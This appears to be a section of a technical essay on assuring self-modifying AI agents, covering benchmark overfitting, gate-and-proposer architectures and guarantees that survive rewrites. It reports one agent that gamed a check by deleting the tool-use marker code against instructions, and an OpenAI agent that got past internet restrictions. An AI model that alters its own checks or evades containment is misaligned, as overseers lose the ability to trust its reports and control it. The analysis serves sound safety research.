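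Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Progress soon slowed in a comparison where the original agent made all the modifications. The improvements also carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the original agent solved 19.0%.

The results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, show why tests used during a search overstate its success. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to only 30.7%. The original agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. A more likely explanation is that the search selected an agent that suited those tasks, partly by luck. An assurance case should use results from tasks that were not used in the selection.

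### How an agent gamed its check

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes made up tool results instead of using the tool. The agent's code recorded markers whenever it actually used a tool. A scoring program checked the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. The maximum score was 2.

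One agent reached 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, because it had deleted the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The fault was still there, but the scoring program could no longer detect it.

The agents could not see the scoring functions. Zhang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that such gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. This is direct evidence that the agents were not indifferent to checking. Hiding the functions did not eliminate the gaming, because the agents still controlled the records that the functions read.

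The experiment scored each agent on only three tasks. Even if an agent genuinely made no imaginary tool calls in three independent, representative tasks, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes them in fewer than about 63% of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, confined the self-modification to coding performance, and recorded every change. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. The record is especially useful because a reviewer can see the deleted markers in the agent's edits. But someone has to read the record, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated modification could make the code increasingly hard to understand.

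Other systems change more of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for an agent and its descendants together (a clade). It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. A test run before the task therefore covers a version of the agent that may no longer exist by the end. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make even the procedure for modifying the agent editable.

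### Losing safety behaviour that nobody measures

Selecting agents by their test results protects only the properties those tests measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards agents that can no longer edit code, but its main experiments scored agents on coding and had no equivalent test for safety behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify a fault over successive generations if the benchmark leaves out safety. The deleted markers are a small example, in which an agent lost a safeguard and its score rose.

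Losses can also build up by chance. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of disabling a safeguard that no test covers. After 30 rewrites, there is about a 45% chance that the safeguard has been disabled. If a test after each rewrite catches 95% of these failures, the chance falls to about 3%. These figures hold only if the safeguard has no effect on the benchmark score. If disabling it raises the score, selection will favour agents without it.

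A classifier that keeps learning can have the same problem even if its code never changes. If a robot retrains on data from a dry summer, it may get worse at recognising an occupied crossing in fog, and tests on recent data will not reveal this. Engineers can keep a permanent set of foggy examples and reject any version that does worse on them. They need to keep these examples out of the training data, or the classifier may memorise them without learning to handle fog.

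### Whether the architecture transfers

The argument for transferring the established methods depends on keeping the checker and its rule for accepting changes fixed. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) divides a self-modifying system into the part that changes, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The proposer can be a language model, but it has to supply evidence with each change, and only the gate needs to be trustworthy. This resembles the arrangement in which a learner proposes a configuration and a verifier approves it.

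Amin demonstrates the idea on a programming language whose programs can redefine how the language applies functions. One change makes (2 3 4), which has a number where a function should be, return the product 24, while (+ 1 2) still returns 3. The gate accepts this change because a machine-checked proof shows that existing programs keep their meaning. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result because no such proof exists. In one version, the gate's rules can also change, but only if another gate one level up accepts the change.

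The example shows that open-ended change and proof are compatible when the rule is precise. The same rule would be hard to apply to a language model, because a model already gives some answer to every input and preserving all those answers would leave nothing to improve. Engineers would need a rule that protects only the important behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one for much of what people want from an AI system.

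The opposing argument is that open-ended change invalidates the model a guarantee depends on. For example, the formulas that Filieri and colleagues derive in advance cover only the few probabilities that engineers expect to change. An agent that rewrites its code can add states and transitions that none of the formulas include.

Researchers also have reasons to let a system change the parts of itself that are still fixed. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, criticise existing self-improvement processes as rigid and argue that agents should evaluate and adapt how they learn. An agent that does this well may improve faster, but engineers then have fewer fixed parts on which to base claims about its next version.

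The two arguments apply to different guarantees. A rule about what crosses a fixed boundary, such as backing up a customer's records before deleting them, can be checked without a model of the agent. It survives any rewrite as long as every deletion still passes through the checker. A property proved about the code survives if each new version comes with a new proof. A measured failure rate, or a probability calculated from a Markov chain, describes one version and has to be established again for the next. In Simplex, a rewritten controller can use the same fallback, provided the rewrite has not affected the sensors, power or switching the fallback needs.

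Boundaries can also fail, as when an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions in September 2026. The assumption that the agent could not reach outside systems was false, and a checker at a boundary cannot stop an agent that can go around it. The incident is not evidence that self-modification caused the failure, but if an agent can also rewrite itself, engineers have to defend the boundary against versions they have never tested.
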